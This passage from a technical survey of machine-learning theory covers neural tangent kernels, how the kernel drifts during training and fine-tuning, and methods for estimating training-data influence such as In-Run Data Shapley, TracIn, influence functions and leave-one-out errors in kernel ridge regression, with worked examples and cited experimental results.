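The approximation recomputes the Jacobian before every step, so it doesn't assume a frozen kernel. In a small network trained to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, it stayed close to the real outputs when the learning rate was small, and its error grew with the learning rate. It was far more accurate than a single linear approximation around the initial parameters. AdamW needed smaller learning rates than plain stochastic gradient descent for the approximation to be equally accurate.

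The difference between optimizers comes from the length of their steps. A plain gradient step has length $\eta\|g\|$. Adam's first step changes each parameter by about $\eta$, so its length is about $\eta\sqrt d$ for $d$ parameters. For a model with 400 million parameters and a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, that is about 0.4. A plain step with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and a gradient of length 1 has length 0.0001, so the Adam step is about 4,000 times longer despite its smaller learning rate.

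Later Adam steps are usually shorter, because gradients with opposite signs partly cancel in the running average. The error also depends on how sharply the loss curves along the step, so a longer step doesn't always give a larger error. Still, the error measured with plain gradient descent at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ is a poor guide to the error with AdamW at the same rate.

### Why a batch's effect is not the sum of its members' effects

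To first order, the effects of several gradients on the loss on $a$ add up. Curvature breaks this rule. Suppose one step uses the sum of the gradients of two examples, $c$ and $e$. Up to second order, it changes the loss on $a$ by

$$-\eta\,g_a^\top(g_c+g_e)+\frac{\eta^2}{2}(g_c+g_e)^\top H_a(g_c+g_e).$$

Subtracting the effects of two separate steps from the same starting point leaves only the cross-term:

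$$\eta^2\,g_c^\top H_a\,g_e .$$

The linear example from the beginning shows the effect of the cross-term. At a learning rate of 0.1, a step on $c$ lowers the loss on $a$ by 0.255. If $e$ is a copy of $c$, adding their separate effects predicts a fall of 0.51. A joint step on $c$ and $e$ moves the output on $a$ from 0 to 0.6, which lowers its loss by only 0.42. The difference equals the cross-term, $0.1^2\times9=0.09$. The second copy lowers the loss less because the first has already moved the output closer to its target.

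Examples that push in opposite directions have the reverse effect. If the target of $e$ is $-1$ instead of 1, a separate step on $e$ raises the loss on $a$ by 0.345. The separate effects add up to a rise of 0.09, but the joint step changes nothing, because the two gradients cancel.

Training usually averages the gradients in a batch instead of adding them, so the matching comparison is with the average of the single-example effects. Jiao and Xiong derive the gap for plain gradient steps. In the notation used here, it is

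$$\text{average single-step change}-\text{batch-step change}=\frac{\eta^2}{2}\operatorname{tr}(H_a\Sigma_B)+O(\eta^3),$$

where $\Sigma_B$ is the covariance of the gradients in the batch. The gap is zero if all the gradients are identical. If the loss on $a$ curves upward, the gap is positive, so single-example scores underestimate the value of a varied batch. Averaging cancels much of the movement that is peculiar to each example, and that movement would otherwise add to the loss through the curvature.

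In experiments on language models, Jiao and Xiong built groups of computer-generated training texts, took one AdamW step on each group, and measured the change in loss on 128 reference examples. They compared this change with the average change after a separate step on each text in the group.

| | Pre-training test | Post-training test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Repro-400M | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
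| Learning rate | $2\times10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ |
| Examples per group | 5,120 or 10,240 | 128 or 512 |
| Number of groups | 1,000 or 500 | 1,000 or 500 |

They chose the groups so that the averages of the single-example effects were almost equal. In the pre-training test, the averages all lay between −0.00685 and −0.00657. The effects of the joint steps varied much more widely. They would have been almost equal too if effects were additive, so this is strong evidence against additivity.

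The gap was larger for groups with more varied gradients (rank correlation 0.58 to 0.63). The measure of variety was one minus the average cosine similarity between distinct examples' gradients, so it is high when off-diagonal agreement, normalized for gradient length, is low. Gradient variety predicted the gap better than measures based on the texts, such as how well a group compresses.

This correlation doesn't prove that curvature caused the gap, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps and the experiment used AdamW. If AdamW starts with empty running averages, its effects are not additive even to first order. Suppose two examples have gradients of 3 and −1 for some parameter. Separate first steps move that parameter by $-\eta$ and $+\eta$, which average to zero. The mean gradient is 1, so a first step on both examples together moves it by $-\eta$. This gap is proportional to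 $\eta$, not $\eta^2$ like the gap from curvature, but it also tends to grow when the gradients disagree. Repeating the experiment at several learning rates would help separate the two explanations.

### Dividing a batch's effect among its examples

In-Run Data Shapley assigns each example a share of a batch's effect, even though the examples' effects aren't additive. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among participants. An example's share is the contribution it makes when added to the examples before it, averaged over every possible order.

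With only the first-order term, the order makes no difference, and the share of $c$ is $-\eta\,g_a^\top g_c$. The second-order term adds the example's own curvature term and half of each cross-term that involves it. For a step on the sum of the gradients in batch $B$, the share becomes

$$-\eta\,g_a^\top g_c+\frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g_c^\top H_a\sum_{e\in B}g_e .$$

The same training example can therefore receive a different score in a different batch. The scores in a batch add up to the second-order estimate of the whole batch's effect, but an example's score doesn't predict what a step on that example alone would do.

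Adam makes the division harder. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) replaces the gradient in the first-order score with Adam's update, giving

$$-\eta\,g_a^\top\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}.$$

Here $m_t$ and $v_t$ are Adam's running averages of the gradient and its square, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The examples' gradients add up in $m_t$, so it is easy to divide among them. But $v_t$ contains the square of the batch gradient, so one example's contribution depends on the others. Holding $v_t$ fixed makes the update a sum of contributions from each example, but ignores this dependence.

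### What happens after the step

A one-step test can be accurate and still reveal little about the lasting effect of an example. Suppose training takes a step on $c$ and then a step on $e$. The step on $c$ changes the gradient of $e$ by about $-\eta H_e g_c$, so the next step differs from the one that training would have taken without $c$. This changes the loss on $a$ by an additional

$$\eta^2\,g_a^\top H_e\,g_c .$$

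A test that restores the parameters after the step on $c$ does not measure this indirect effect, which is small for one later step but accumulates. Under plain gradient descent, a small displacement along a direction with constant curvature $\lambda$ shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\lambda$ at each later step. With Chen, Niu and colleagues' learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and curvature of 200, this factor is 0.98, so about 36% of the displacement remains after 50 steps. The one-step error can therefore be below 1% even though later training soon removes most of the effect. The displacement lasts longer in flatter directions and grows in directions of negative curvature.

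Small errors can also become large relative to the net change. Suppose the loss on $a$ falls by a total of 11 in some steps and rises by a total of 10 in others, for a net fall of 1. If the formula overestimates every fall and underestimates every rise by 1%, the errors add up to 0.21, or 21% of the net change. The curvature of convex losses tends to produce such errors.

In-Run Data Shapley partly addresses the problem of later steps by recomputing its scores throughout training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that this requires having the validation data from the start. Each score still covers only the immediate effect of its own step. Measuring the full effect of an example requires retraining the network without it.

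Jiao and Xiong's experiments give some evidence that one-step measurements can still help to choose training data. They trained the 400-million-parameter model for 400 steps on groups chosen by different scores, with a peak learning rate 150 times that of the one-step test. The model averaged 32.0% on eight benchmarks when they chose groups of 5,120 texts by joint effect, 31.2% when they used single-example effects, and 30.9% when they chose at random. Almost all of the difference between the first two averages came from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, where accuracy was 16.2% with joint effects and 10.3% with single-example effects.

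## How much the kernel changes over a whole training run

The one-step formula uses the kernel at the network's current parameters. If the kernel stayed the same throughout training, the starting network would be enough to forecast every later step. With squared loss and continuous-time training, the residuals on the $N$ training examples would follow

$$r(t)=e^{-Kt/N}\,r(0),$$

where $K$ is the starting kernel matrix. Errors along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues would vanish quickly and the others slowly, and the outputs on all other examples would follow from the same kernel. A real network comes close to this only if training ends before its weights have moved far enough to change its Jacobians.

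### Why the kernel freezes in very wide networks

*Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) extended Jacot and colleagues' constant-kernel result to gradient descent with finite steps. It showed that, for squared loss and a learning rate below a critical value, the kernel of a network of width $m$ changes by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt m$ over the whole run.

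The kernel changes so little because the network can fit the target by changing each of many weights slightly. Suppose a network's output is a sum over $m$ hidden units, divided by $\sqrt m$. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight is then about $1/\sqrt m$, so training moves each weight by about $1/\sqrt m$. Each of these movements changes the output by about $1/m$, and $m$ of them together are enough to fit the target. Each weight starts at a size of about 1, so when $m$ is large, a movement of $1/\sqrt m$ barely changes the weight or the derivatives that depend on it.

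A wider version of the earlier model $f(x)=u\,v\,x$ shows this exactly:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}u_iv_i\,x,\qquad K_{ac}=\kappa\,x_ax_c,\qquad \kappa=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m(u_i^2+v_i^2).$$

Train it in continuous time on the input 1, and let $f$ be the output on that input and $r$ the residual. Then

$$\frac{df}{dt}=-r\kappa,\qquad \frac{d\kappa}{dt}=-\frac{4rf}{m},$$

so the quantity $\kappa^2-4f^2/m$ never changes. If the output starts at 0, $\kappa$ starts at 2 and training ends when the output reaches the target $y$, the final value is

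$$\kappa_{\text{end}}=2\sqrt{1+\frac{y^2}{m}}.$$

For a target of 1, the kernel grows by 41% when $m=1$ but by only 0.5% when $m=100$. At large widths the drift shrinks in proportion to $1/m$, faster than the $1/\sqrt m$ that the theorem guarantees. Lee and colleagues also found a rate closer to $1/m$ when they trained ReLU networks of different widths on MNIST.

A kernel that barely changes during training can still differ noticeably from its infinite-width value. If the starting weights are independent and standard normal, $\kappa$ starts at 2 on average, with a standard deviation of $2/\sqrt m$. At width $m = 100$, the starting kernel therefore typically differs from its limit by about 10%, while training changes it by only about 0.5%.

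The limit on the learning rate is also essential. Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues studied a model of this kind with finite steps in *The Large Learning Rate Phase of Deep Learning* (2020). One step changes $\kappa$ by $(\eta^2r^2\kappa-4\eta rf)/m$, which is negligible in a wide network as long as the output and the residual stay moderate. But above a learning rate of $2/\kappa$, the output oscillates and grows until it is about as large as $\sqrt m$. The kernel then drops substantially, however wide the network is, and training settles down if the learning rate was below about $4/\kappa$. The oscillations reduce the curvature, as they do at the edge of stability.

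### Output scaling can freeze the kernel or keep it moving

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2019) showed in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that multiplying a model's output by a large constant keeps the kernel nearly fixed, as large width does, provided that the output starts at zero. The weights then need to move only slightly to produce a given change in output. They called this regime lazy training.

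In the model above, replace the factor $1/\sqrt m$ with a general scale $s$. The kernel then grows over training by the factor

$$\frac{\kappa_{\text{end}}}{\kappa_{\text{start}}}=\sqrt{1+\frac{y^2}{m^2s^2}}.$$

For a target of 1, this gives the following growth:

| Output scale $s$ | Width 1 | Width 100 | Width 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1/\sqrt m$ | 41% | 0.5% | 0.005% |
| $10/\sqrt m$ | 0.5% | 0.005% | 0.00005% |
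| $1/m$ | 41% | 41% | 41% |

Multiplying the output by 10 reduces the kernel's change during training as much as making the network 100 times wider. With a scale of $1/m$ (mean-field scaling), the kernel grows by the same proportion at every width. The derivatives are smaller, so the learning rate must increase with the width to keep training at the same speed.

*Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (Yang and Hu, 2021) extended this idea to deep networks. Its maximal update parameterization sets each layer's starting weights and learning rate so that the layer's features still change during training as the network gets wider. A wide network's kernel can therefore stay fixed or change during training, depending on how the starting weights and learning rates scale with width.

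A frozen kernel can also reduce performance. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks for image recognition performed worse when scaling put them in the lazy regime.

### Image classifiers trained from scratch

To measure drift, researchers usually compare two kernel matrices by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(K,K')=\frac{\sum_{a,c}K_{ac}K'_{ac}}{\sqrt{\sum_{a,c}K_{ac}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{a,c}K_{ac}'^2}}.$$

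If the network has several outputs, the sums run over all entries of the kernel blocks. The cosine is 1 if one kernel is a positive multiple of the other, so it measures changes in the kernel's direction but not in its size.

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) used one minus this cosine to track the kernel of a ResNet-20 image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed rapidly in the first two or three epochs, then at a slower, constant rate. The same pattern appeared with a constant learning rate, so the slowdown did not come from the usual learning-rate cuts late in training.

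They also tested how useful the kernel would be if it stopped changing. They trained the network normally up to a chosen epoch, then replaced it with its linear approximation at that point and trained only the approximation. Switching after three or four epochs gave less than a third of the error of switching at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 of the usual 200 epochs roughly matched normal training. The early changes made the kernel much better suited to the task, and a theory based on the starting kernel doesn't account for that improvement.

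Large steps explain only part of the difference. Fort and colleagues repeated the comparison, but trained the real network at a very low learning rate after the switch. The real network still did better than its linear approximation if the switch came within the first few epochs, but the two performed about equally well after later switches. These experiments are from 2020 and cover small image classifiers, but they are still a clear example of training improving the kernel.

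### The claim that linearized attention never reaches the limit

Attention, the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens, may make the infinite-width limit harder to reach. Minoza, Medina and Ibañez (2026), in *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width*, estimate that a network with a simplified form of attention would need a width above $10^{24}$ on MNIST and $10^{29}$ on CIFAR-10 to reach that limit.

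The model is far from a normal transformer. Let $X$ be the matrix whose rows are the $n$ training images, each scaled to length 1. The attention step replaces $X$ with $XX^\top X$, which mixes each image with the images similar to it. This step has no trainable weights and happens once, before training. An ordinary two-layer ReLU network then learns from the mixed images.

The width estimate comes from the matrix of dot products between images, $G=XX^\top$. The mixing step turns $G$ into $G^3$, which cubes its condition number $\kappa_d$, the ratio of its largest to its smallest positive eigenvalue. Minoza and colleagues conclude that the starting kernel is close to its infinite-width value only if the width is of the order

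$$m\sim\kappa_d^6\,n\log n.$$

On MNIST, the condition number is about 1,200 and $n$ is 60,000, so the required width is about $2\times10^{24}$. On CIFAR-10, the condition number is about 8,700 and the required width is about $2\times10^{29}$. Because the required width grows with the sixth power of the condition number, halving the condition number would cut the width by a factor of 64.

The proof shows that a certain width is large enough, but a much smaller width could be enough too, because the proof uses the matrix Bernstein inequality, which only puts an upper limit on how far a random matrix is likely to be from its average. The criterion is also strict. It requires the kernel to be accurate even for its smallest positive eigenvalue, although a network learns extremely slowly along the corresponding eigenvector.

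Minoza and colleagues also trained networks with widths of up to 4,096 for 500 epochs and measured how far the networks' predictions were from those of the infinite-width kernel.

| Data and network | Width 16 | Width 1,024 | Width 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, plain ReLU network | 45.1 | 39.9 | 39.2 |
| MNIST, with linearized attention | 10.3 | 33.3 | 43.4 |
| CIFAR-10, plain ReLU network | 246.2 | 101.7 | 56.9 |
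| CIFAR-10, with linearized attention | 3.7 | 10.4 | 12.6 |

The distances for the attention networks grew over this range, which is evidence against convergence at these widths. But on CIFAR-10, these networks were much closer to their infinite-width predictions than the plain networks were. The result doesn't carry over directly to the softmax attention that transformers normally use. When the researchers tried softmax attention, the distance was nearly zero because the attention step gave all images almost identical features.

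Minoza and colleagues note that the theorem concerns the kernel before training. It compares a random starting kernel with its infinite-width limit. The model with $m$ pairs of weights showed that a kernel can be far from that limit and still hardly change during training. Fine-tuning doesn't depend on this limit, because it starts from the kernel of an already trained network.

### How to read a cosine of 0.99

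The rapid early changes that Fort and colleagues observed may already be over when fine-tuning begins, so the kernel is more likely to stay nearly fixed during fine-tuning. The evidence is mostly cosines close to 1 between old and new kernels, which can overstate the agreement. If two kernels have a cosine of $\rho$, the best rescaling of the old kernel still leaves a share $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ of the new one unexplained, measured by the root of the summed squares of the entries.

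| Cosine | Unexplained share of the new kernel |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 4% |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 31% |
| 0.92 | 39% |

The unexplained part can also be important even when its share is small. Suppose a model with one output sorts texts into two equally common classes. At the start, the kernel is 10.5 for every pair of texts. After some training, it is 11 for pairs from the same class and 10 for pairs from different classes. The cosine between the initial and later kernels is 0.999.

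Suppose a gradient step uses a large batch with residuals of −1 for one class and +1 for the other. With the starting kernel, the two halves of the batch cancel and no output changes. With the later kernel, the step moves every output by $\eta/2$ in the right direction. The similarity that all texts share dominates the cosine but cancels in this step, so only the small difference between the classes moves the outputs.

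### Directional stability in fine-tuned language models

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning changes the size of a language model's kernel but hardly its direction. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA for ten epochs on tasks from finance, medicine, law and psychology, and compared the kernel after each epoch with the starting kernel. The cosine between the two, averaged over three runs, was above 0.99 in almost every case and never below 0.978.

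On the financial task, they also tested two more models and two other fine-tuning methods. The cosines were again mostly above 0.99, but full fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B, which updates all its weights, gave values between 0.985 and 0.988. In 50-epoch runs with Llama, the cosine stayed above 0.997 at learning rates of 0.0002 and 0.002, but training diverged at 0.02.

If only the size of the kernel changes, the starting kernel still predicts the path that the outputs follow, but not how fast they follow it. Doubling the kernel has the same effect as doubling the learning rate. Wang and colleagues turn this into a theorem for continuous-time training. If the cosine stays at or above $1-\epsilon$, then after a suitable change of time scale, the outputs move as they would under the starting kernel plus an error of at most

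$$\eta\,\|K_0\|\,\frac{\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{1-\epsilon}\,\|r\|,$$

where $K_0$ is the starting kernel and $r$ contains the residuals of all examples. For a cosine of 0.99, the error is at most 14% of $\eta\|K_0\|\|r\|$. But the actual movement under the starting kernel is $\eta K_0r$, which can be much smaller than this product. In the example with two classes it is zero, so the theorem allows an error larger than the predicted movement. The bound also applies at each moment, and errors can accumulate over a run.

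A second limitation is the choice of kernel. To make computation practical, Wang and colleagues use a rescaled sum-of-logits kernel, which measures a change in the outputs that softmax ignores. They found that its rankings of pairs closely match the trace kernel's, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. But the trace kernel leaves out interactions between different outputs, so the pairwise kernel term could change more than either kernel does.

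Kernel regression with the starting kernel reached an accuracy of 71.6% on the financial tasks, compared with 77.3% for fine-tuning on 1,000 examples. On the legal tasks, kernel regression reached 54.5% and fine-tuning 52.4%, and on the psychological task they reached 88.4% and 85.1%. These accuracies are close, but two methods can be similarly accurate and still make different predictions. Fine-tuning also lowered the model's average accuracy on the legal tasks from 58.9%, so matching it there is weak evidence that the kernel captures what a model learns.

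### Measurements on LLaMA-3-8B

*Where You Backpropagate Matters* (Kowsher and Chen, 2026) reports larger changes in direction. The paper proposes saving memory by computing gradients through only some of the tokens in a text. Kowsher and Chen fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and in every group of weights the average change was below 1.1% of the original length. The attention weights that carry content moved most, by about 1%, while those that determine how much attention each token gets moved by 0.2% to 0.5%.

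Kowsher and Chen point out that small changes in the weights are only indirect evidence of a stable kernel. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 32 weights in a row, all equal to 1. Raising every weight by 1% multiplies the kernel by $1.01^{62}$, an increase of 85%. Transformers are less sensitive to weight changes than this model because they add each layer's result to its input and normalize the sums, but the example shows why the kernel has to be measured directly.

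They therefore also compared kernels before and after fine-tuning, at four depths and five token positions. On BoolQ, the cosines ranged from 0.955 to 0.990, with a median of 0.980. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, they ranged from 0.92 to 0.97. Almost all of the change on ARC-Challenge happened in the first of four epochs, after which the cosines moved by only 0.0015 on average.

These kernels consist of dot products between the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes for each token. At the last layer, such a kernel equals, up to normalization, the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the output weights, and it leaves out the contribution of all earlier weights. At lower layers, it describes a linear readout that the model doesn't have. The measurements show that the model's internal representation of the texts changed moderately, but the full tangent kernel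 could have changed more or less.

A few directions also dominate these kernels. Kowsher and Chen divided the sum of each kernel's eigenvalues by the largest one and got values between 1.5 and 5.2 across three language models, so the largest eigenvalue makes up between 19% and 67% of the sum. As in the two-class example, changes in the weaker directions have little effect on the cosine.

### Keeping the weights close with a penalty

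Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, try to create the frozen-kernel regime instead of looking for it in ordinary fine-tuning. They add a penalty to the loss,

$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|w-w_0\|^2,$$

which pulls the weights $w$ back towards their pretrained values $w_0$. If the outputs change by at most $L$ and the Jacobian by at most $\beta$ per unit of movement in the weights, the kernel changes by at most $2L\beta\,\|w-w_0\|$. For squared loss, continuous-time training and a constant penalty, they also prove that

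$$\|w_t-w_0\|\le 2L\,\|r_0\|\,\frac{1-e^{-\lambda t}}{\lambda},$$

where $r_0$ contains the starting residuals. Without the penalty, this bound grows in proportion to the training time $t$. With it, the bound never exceeds $2L\|r_0\|/\lambda$, so a strong enough penalty keeps the kernel close to its starting value for as long as training lasts.

The paper's main theorem bounds a different quantity, the gap between the outputs of the fine-tuned network and a linear model that starts at the same point. This bound keeps growing with time however strong the penalty is, because the linear model in the proof has no penalty. The linear model can continue to fit the data while the penalty restrains the fine-tuned network.

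In the experiments, Rahimi Afzal and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA and AdamW. They applied the penalty only to weights that met a condition on the direction of the gradient. On SST-2, which consists of film reviews labelled as positive or negative, they obtained these results:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Distance moved by the weights | Gap to the linear model | Accuracy |
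|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.52 | 2.79 | 91.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.59 | 3.40 | 92.4% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 3.22 | 92.8% |
| 10 | 0.34 | 2.30 | 91.2% |
| 50 | 0.29 | 1.71 | 89.3% |

The penalty reliably kept the weights closer to their starting values. A weak penalty widened the gap to the linear model, and only penalties of 5 and above made it smaller than it was without a penalty. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the gap fell unevenly from 1.47 to 1.06, and the strongest penalty lowered accuracy from 79.7% to 74.6%. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues conclude that stronger penalties bring the two models closer together, but in these results that holds consistently only for strong penalties on SST-2.

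### Whether the fine-tuning results conflict

The findings on fine-tuning are compatible because they concern different quantities, as well as different models and tasks. Wang and colleagues measured the direction of an approximate tangent kernel, Kowsher and Chen measured the direction of hidden-state kernels, and Rahimi Afzal and colleagues measured the distance between weights and between outputs. A kernel can keep its direction while its size changes, and that change in size would be enough to make a network's outputs differ from those of a linear model with the starting kernel.

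The results support only the claim that, at ordinary learning rates, fine-tuning changes the overall direction of a language model's kernel far less than replacing the kernel completely would, and that most of the change can come early. They don't show that the kernel stays constant enough to predict individual effects. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues note, citing earlier experiments by Malladi and colleagues, that fine-tuning does not always behave linearly, and they introduced the penalty for this reason.

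The most useful missing experiment would track the full kernel blocks together with the residuals. Comparing the kernel terms from the starting and current kernels for the same pairs of examples would then show directly how much kernel drift changes the effect that a gradient step on one example has on the loss of the other.

### What drift does to predictions

Drift in the kernel makes forecasts from the starting kernel inaccurate, but not the formula that uses the current one. At step $t$, a forecast that combines the starting kernel with the current residuals misses

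$$-\eta\,r_a^\top\bigl(K_{ac}(t)-K_{ac}(0)\bigr)\,r_c$$

of the change in the loss on $a$. This error is proportional to the learning rate, and so is the predicted change. Unlike with the remainder of the one-step formula, a smaller learning rate therefore does not reduce the relative error.

The distinction between remainder and drift also holds over a whole run. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps keeps the amount of training the same. In the smooth regime, this roughly halves the total remainder but leaves the total error from drift about the same. Repeating a run with smaller steps can therefore show which error caused a failed forecast. The low-learning-rate experiments of Fort and colleagues are a test of this kind, and their results are evidence that drift is the cause in the first few epochs.

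How much a change in the kernel matters also depends on what the forecast is for. If the kernel only grows or shrinks, the forecast gets the timing wrong but still ranks the examples correctly by how strongly a given step affects their outputs. A change in the kernel's direction can alter that ranking. Weakly related pairs are again the most vulnerable, because a cosine limits the change over all pairs together but not for any single pair. A shift that is tiny compared with the whole matrix can reverse the sign of a small entry. Methods that choose training data once from the starting kernel, such as Wang and colleagues' method, are exposed to this error. Litman and Guo's optimizer avoids it by computing new gradients at every step.

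A possible compromise is to recompute the kernel once, after the early changes. For Fort and colleagues' ResNet-20, the kernel from epoch 3 or 4 was far more useful than the initial one. In Kowsher and Chen's ARC-Challenge runs, a kernel from the end of the first epoch would probably represent the remaining three epochs well. But such a kernel gives little information about how examples affect each other during the first epoch, when the kernel is changing fastest.

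## Adding up steps and comparing with retraining

We can add up one-step effects over a training run, as In-Run Data Shapley does, to estimate how much each training example contributed to the change in the loss on the observed example. Retraining without an example can give a completely different answer, even if every one-step prediction is accurate.

### Summing the pairwise terms

With plain gradient steps on batches of $b$ examples, the share of training example $c$ in the fall of the loss on $a$ is

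$$S_{ac}=\sum_{t:\,c\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\;r_a(t)^\top K_{ac}(t)\,r_c(t),$$

where the sum runs over the steps whose batch $B_t$ contained $c$. Adding $S_{ac}$ over all training examples gives the total fall in the loss on $a$, apart from the remainders. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues proposed this score in 2020 under the name TracIn. Computing gradients for every pair at every step would be too expensive, so in practice TracIn evaluates the dot products at a few saved checkpoints.

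In the same year, Domingos applied the idea to outputs instead of losses. For a network with one output and continuous-time training on $N$ examples,

$$f_a(T)=f_a(0)-\frac1N\sum_c \bar r_{ac}\,P_{ac},\qquad P_{ac}=\int_0^T K_{ac}(t)\,dt .$$

$P_{ac}$ is the path kernel, and $\bar r_{ac}$ is the average residual of $c$ over the run, weighted by $K_{ac}(t)$. The formula is exact for a smooth network, however much its kernel changes. The coefficient $\bar r_{ac}$ depends on $a$ as well as $c$, and computing it requires the Jacobian of $a$ throughout the run. Ordinary kernel regression instead uses the same coefficient for a given training example in every prediction.

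### Why the sum is not the effect of removal

Suppose the training set contains two copies of an example with input 1 and target 1, and the model is $f(x)=wx$, starting at $w=0$. Training to convergence in small steps lowers the loss on a third example with the same input and target from 0.5 to 0. The copies have equal gradients at every step, so each gets a score of 0.25. But removing one copy and retraining gives the same final loss, because the other copy alone brings $w$ to 1.

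The scores describe the run that took place, whereas removal asks about a different run. To find the difference, reduce the weight of $c$ by a small fraction $\epsilon$ in full-batch training. At each step, the parameters move by an extra $\epsilon\frac{\eta}{N}g_c$ compared with the original run. Because of the indirect effect described earlier, each later step multiplies the existing displacement by $I-\eta H_s$, where $H_s$ is the Hessian of the average training loss at step $s$. The loss on $a$ at the end of the run therefore changes by about

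$$\epsilon\,\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_a(T)^\top\Bigl[\prod_{s=t+1}^{T-1}(I-\eta H_s)\Bigr]g_c(t).$$

TracIn would replace $g_a(T)$ with $g_a(t)$ and leave out the product. The product often matters most because it accounts for how training on the other examples changes when one is missing. In the model with two copies, the product shrinks every early displacement towards zero.

We can compute the expression by working backwards from $g_a(T)$, multiplying by one factor $I-\eta H_s$ at a time. One backward pass through the run gives the effect of every training example on a single observed example. Litman and Guo derive the continuous-time version. For ordinary training, MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) differentiates through the actual training steps, while SOURCE (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) divides the run into segments and treats the curvature within each segment as constant.

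Even an exact derivative gives only the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight. Removing the example reduces its weight to zero, and the effect may not grow in proportion to the reduction.

### The exact answer for a frozen kernel

With a frozen kernel and squared loss, we can calculate the effect of complete removal without retraining. This applies to very wide networks under the conditions in the previous section. If we add a penalty $\frac\lambda2\|w-w_0\|^2$ to the summed loss $\frac12\sum_i(f_i-y_i)^2$ and the outputs start at zero, training to convergence gives kernel ridge regression. The training errors, target minus prediction, are then $\lambda Cy$, where $y$ contains the targets and $C=(K+\lambda I)^{-1}$.

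Let $p$ be the prediction for example $i$ after training without it. If we put $i$ back with $p$ as its target, the same solution remains optimal, because it already fits the added example perfectly. The error on $i$ is then zero, so $[C\tilde y]_i=0$, where $\tilde y$ is $y$ with $y_i$ replaced by $p$. Changing one target changes $[Cy]_i$ by $C_{ii}$ times the change in that target, which gives

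$$y_i-p=\frac{[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}y]_i}{[(K+\lambda I)^{-1}]_{ii}} .$$

This is the leave-one-out error after full training. The leave-one-out losses derived earlier from one batch covered only a single step.

As an example, take two training examples with

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad \lambda=1,\qquad y=(1,0).$$

The inverse of $K+\lambda I$ has $3/8$ on the diagonal and $-1/8$ elsewhere. Multiplying it by $y$ gives $(3/8,-1/8)$, and dividing by the diagonal entries gives leave-one-out errors of $1$ and $-1/3$.

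Refitting confirms both values. Without example 1, the only remaining target is 0, so the model predicts 0 everywhere and its error on example 1 is $1-0=1$. Without example 2, the prediction for example 2 is $K_{21}y_1/(K_{11}+\lambda)=1/3$, and the error is $0-1/3=-1/3$.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 1 | 0 |
| Prediction after fitting both | 5/8 | 1/8 |
| Prediction after removing the example | 0 | 1/3 |
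| True change in the prediction | −0.625 | +0.208 |
| Influence-function estimate | −0.234 | +0.078 |

The average loss is 0.039 on the training examples and 0.278 under leave-one-out, about seven times as much. The ratio depends on leverage, the amount by which an example's own prediction changes when its target changes by one unit. Leverage is $h_{ii}=1-\lambda C_{ii}$, which is $5/8$ for both examples here. An example's training error equals its leave-one-out error multiplied by $1-h_{ii}$.

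*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé, 2026) uses the same identity for ordinary linear regression to study privacy. An attacker can often tell that an example was in the training set because its loss is unusually low. In their linear model, training on an example lowers its loss the most, on average, when the example has high leverage and its target is far from what the true relationship predicts. Both conditions are necessary, because an example with high leverage but a typical target would have a low loss even if it were not in the training set.

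### Influence functions expand at the trained weights

The last row of the table comes from influence functions, a technique from statistics that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in 2017. It needs only the trained weights. Let $H$ be the Hessian of the full training objective at those weights. Removing $c$ changes the outputs on $a$ by about

$$J_a H^{-1} g_c .$$

The inverse Hessian replaces the sum over training steps. If training has settled at a minimum, the gradients and curvature are the same at every later step, and the sum $\eta\sum_k(I-\eta H)^k$ converges to $H^{-1}$. This derivation requires training to have converged and $H$ to be invertible. Training of large networks often stops before convergence, and their Hessians usually have eigenvalues near or even below zero.

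For squared loss, we can also write the influence function with the kernel at the trained weights. Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, do this for a network that predicts the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. They leave out the model's curvature and get a change of

$$\bigl[K(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\bigr]_{ac}\,r_c .$$

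Kernel regression with the trained kernel had an average error of 2.24 kelvin, compared with 2.11 for the network and 21.7 for regression with the initial kernel. The trained kernel captured most of what the network had learned. This result doesn't show that the formula predicts the effect of removing a material, because training without that material would also have produced a different kernel.

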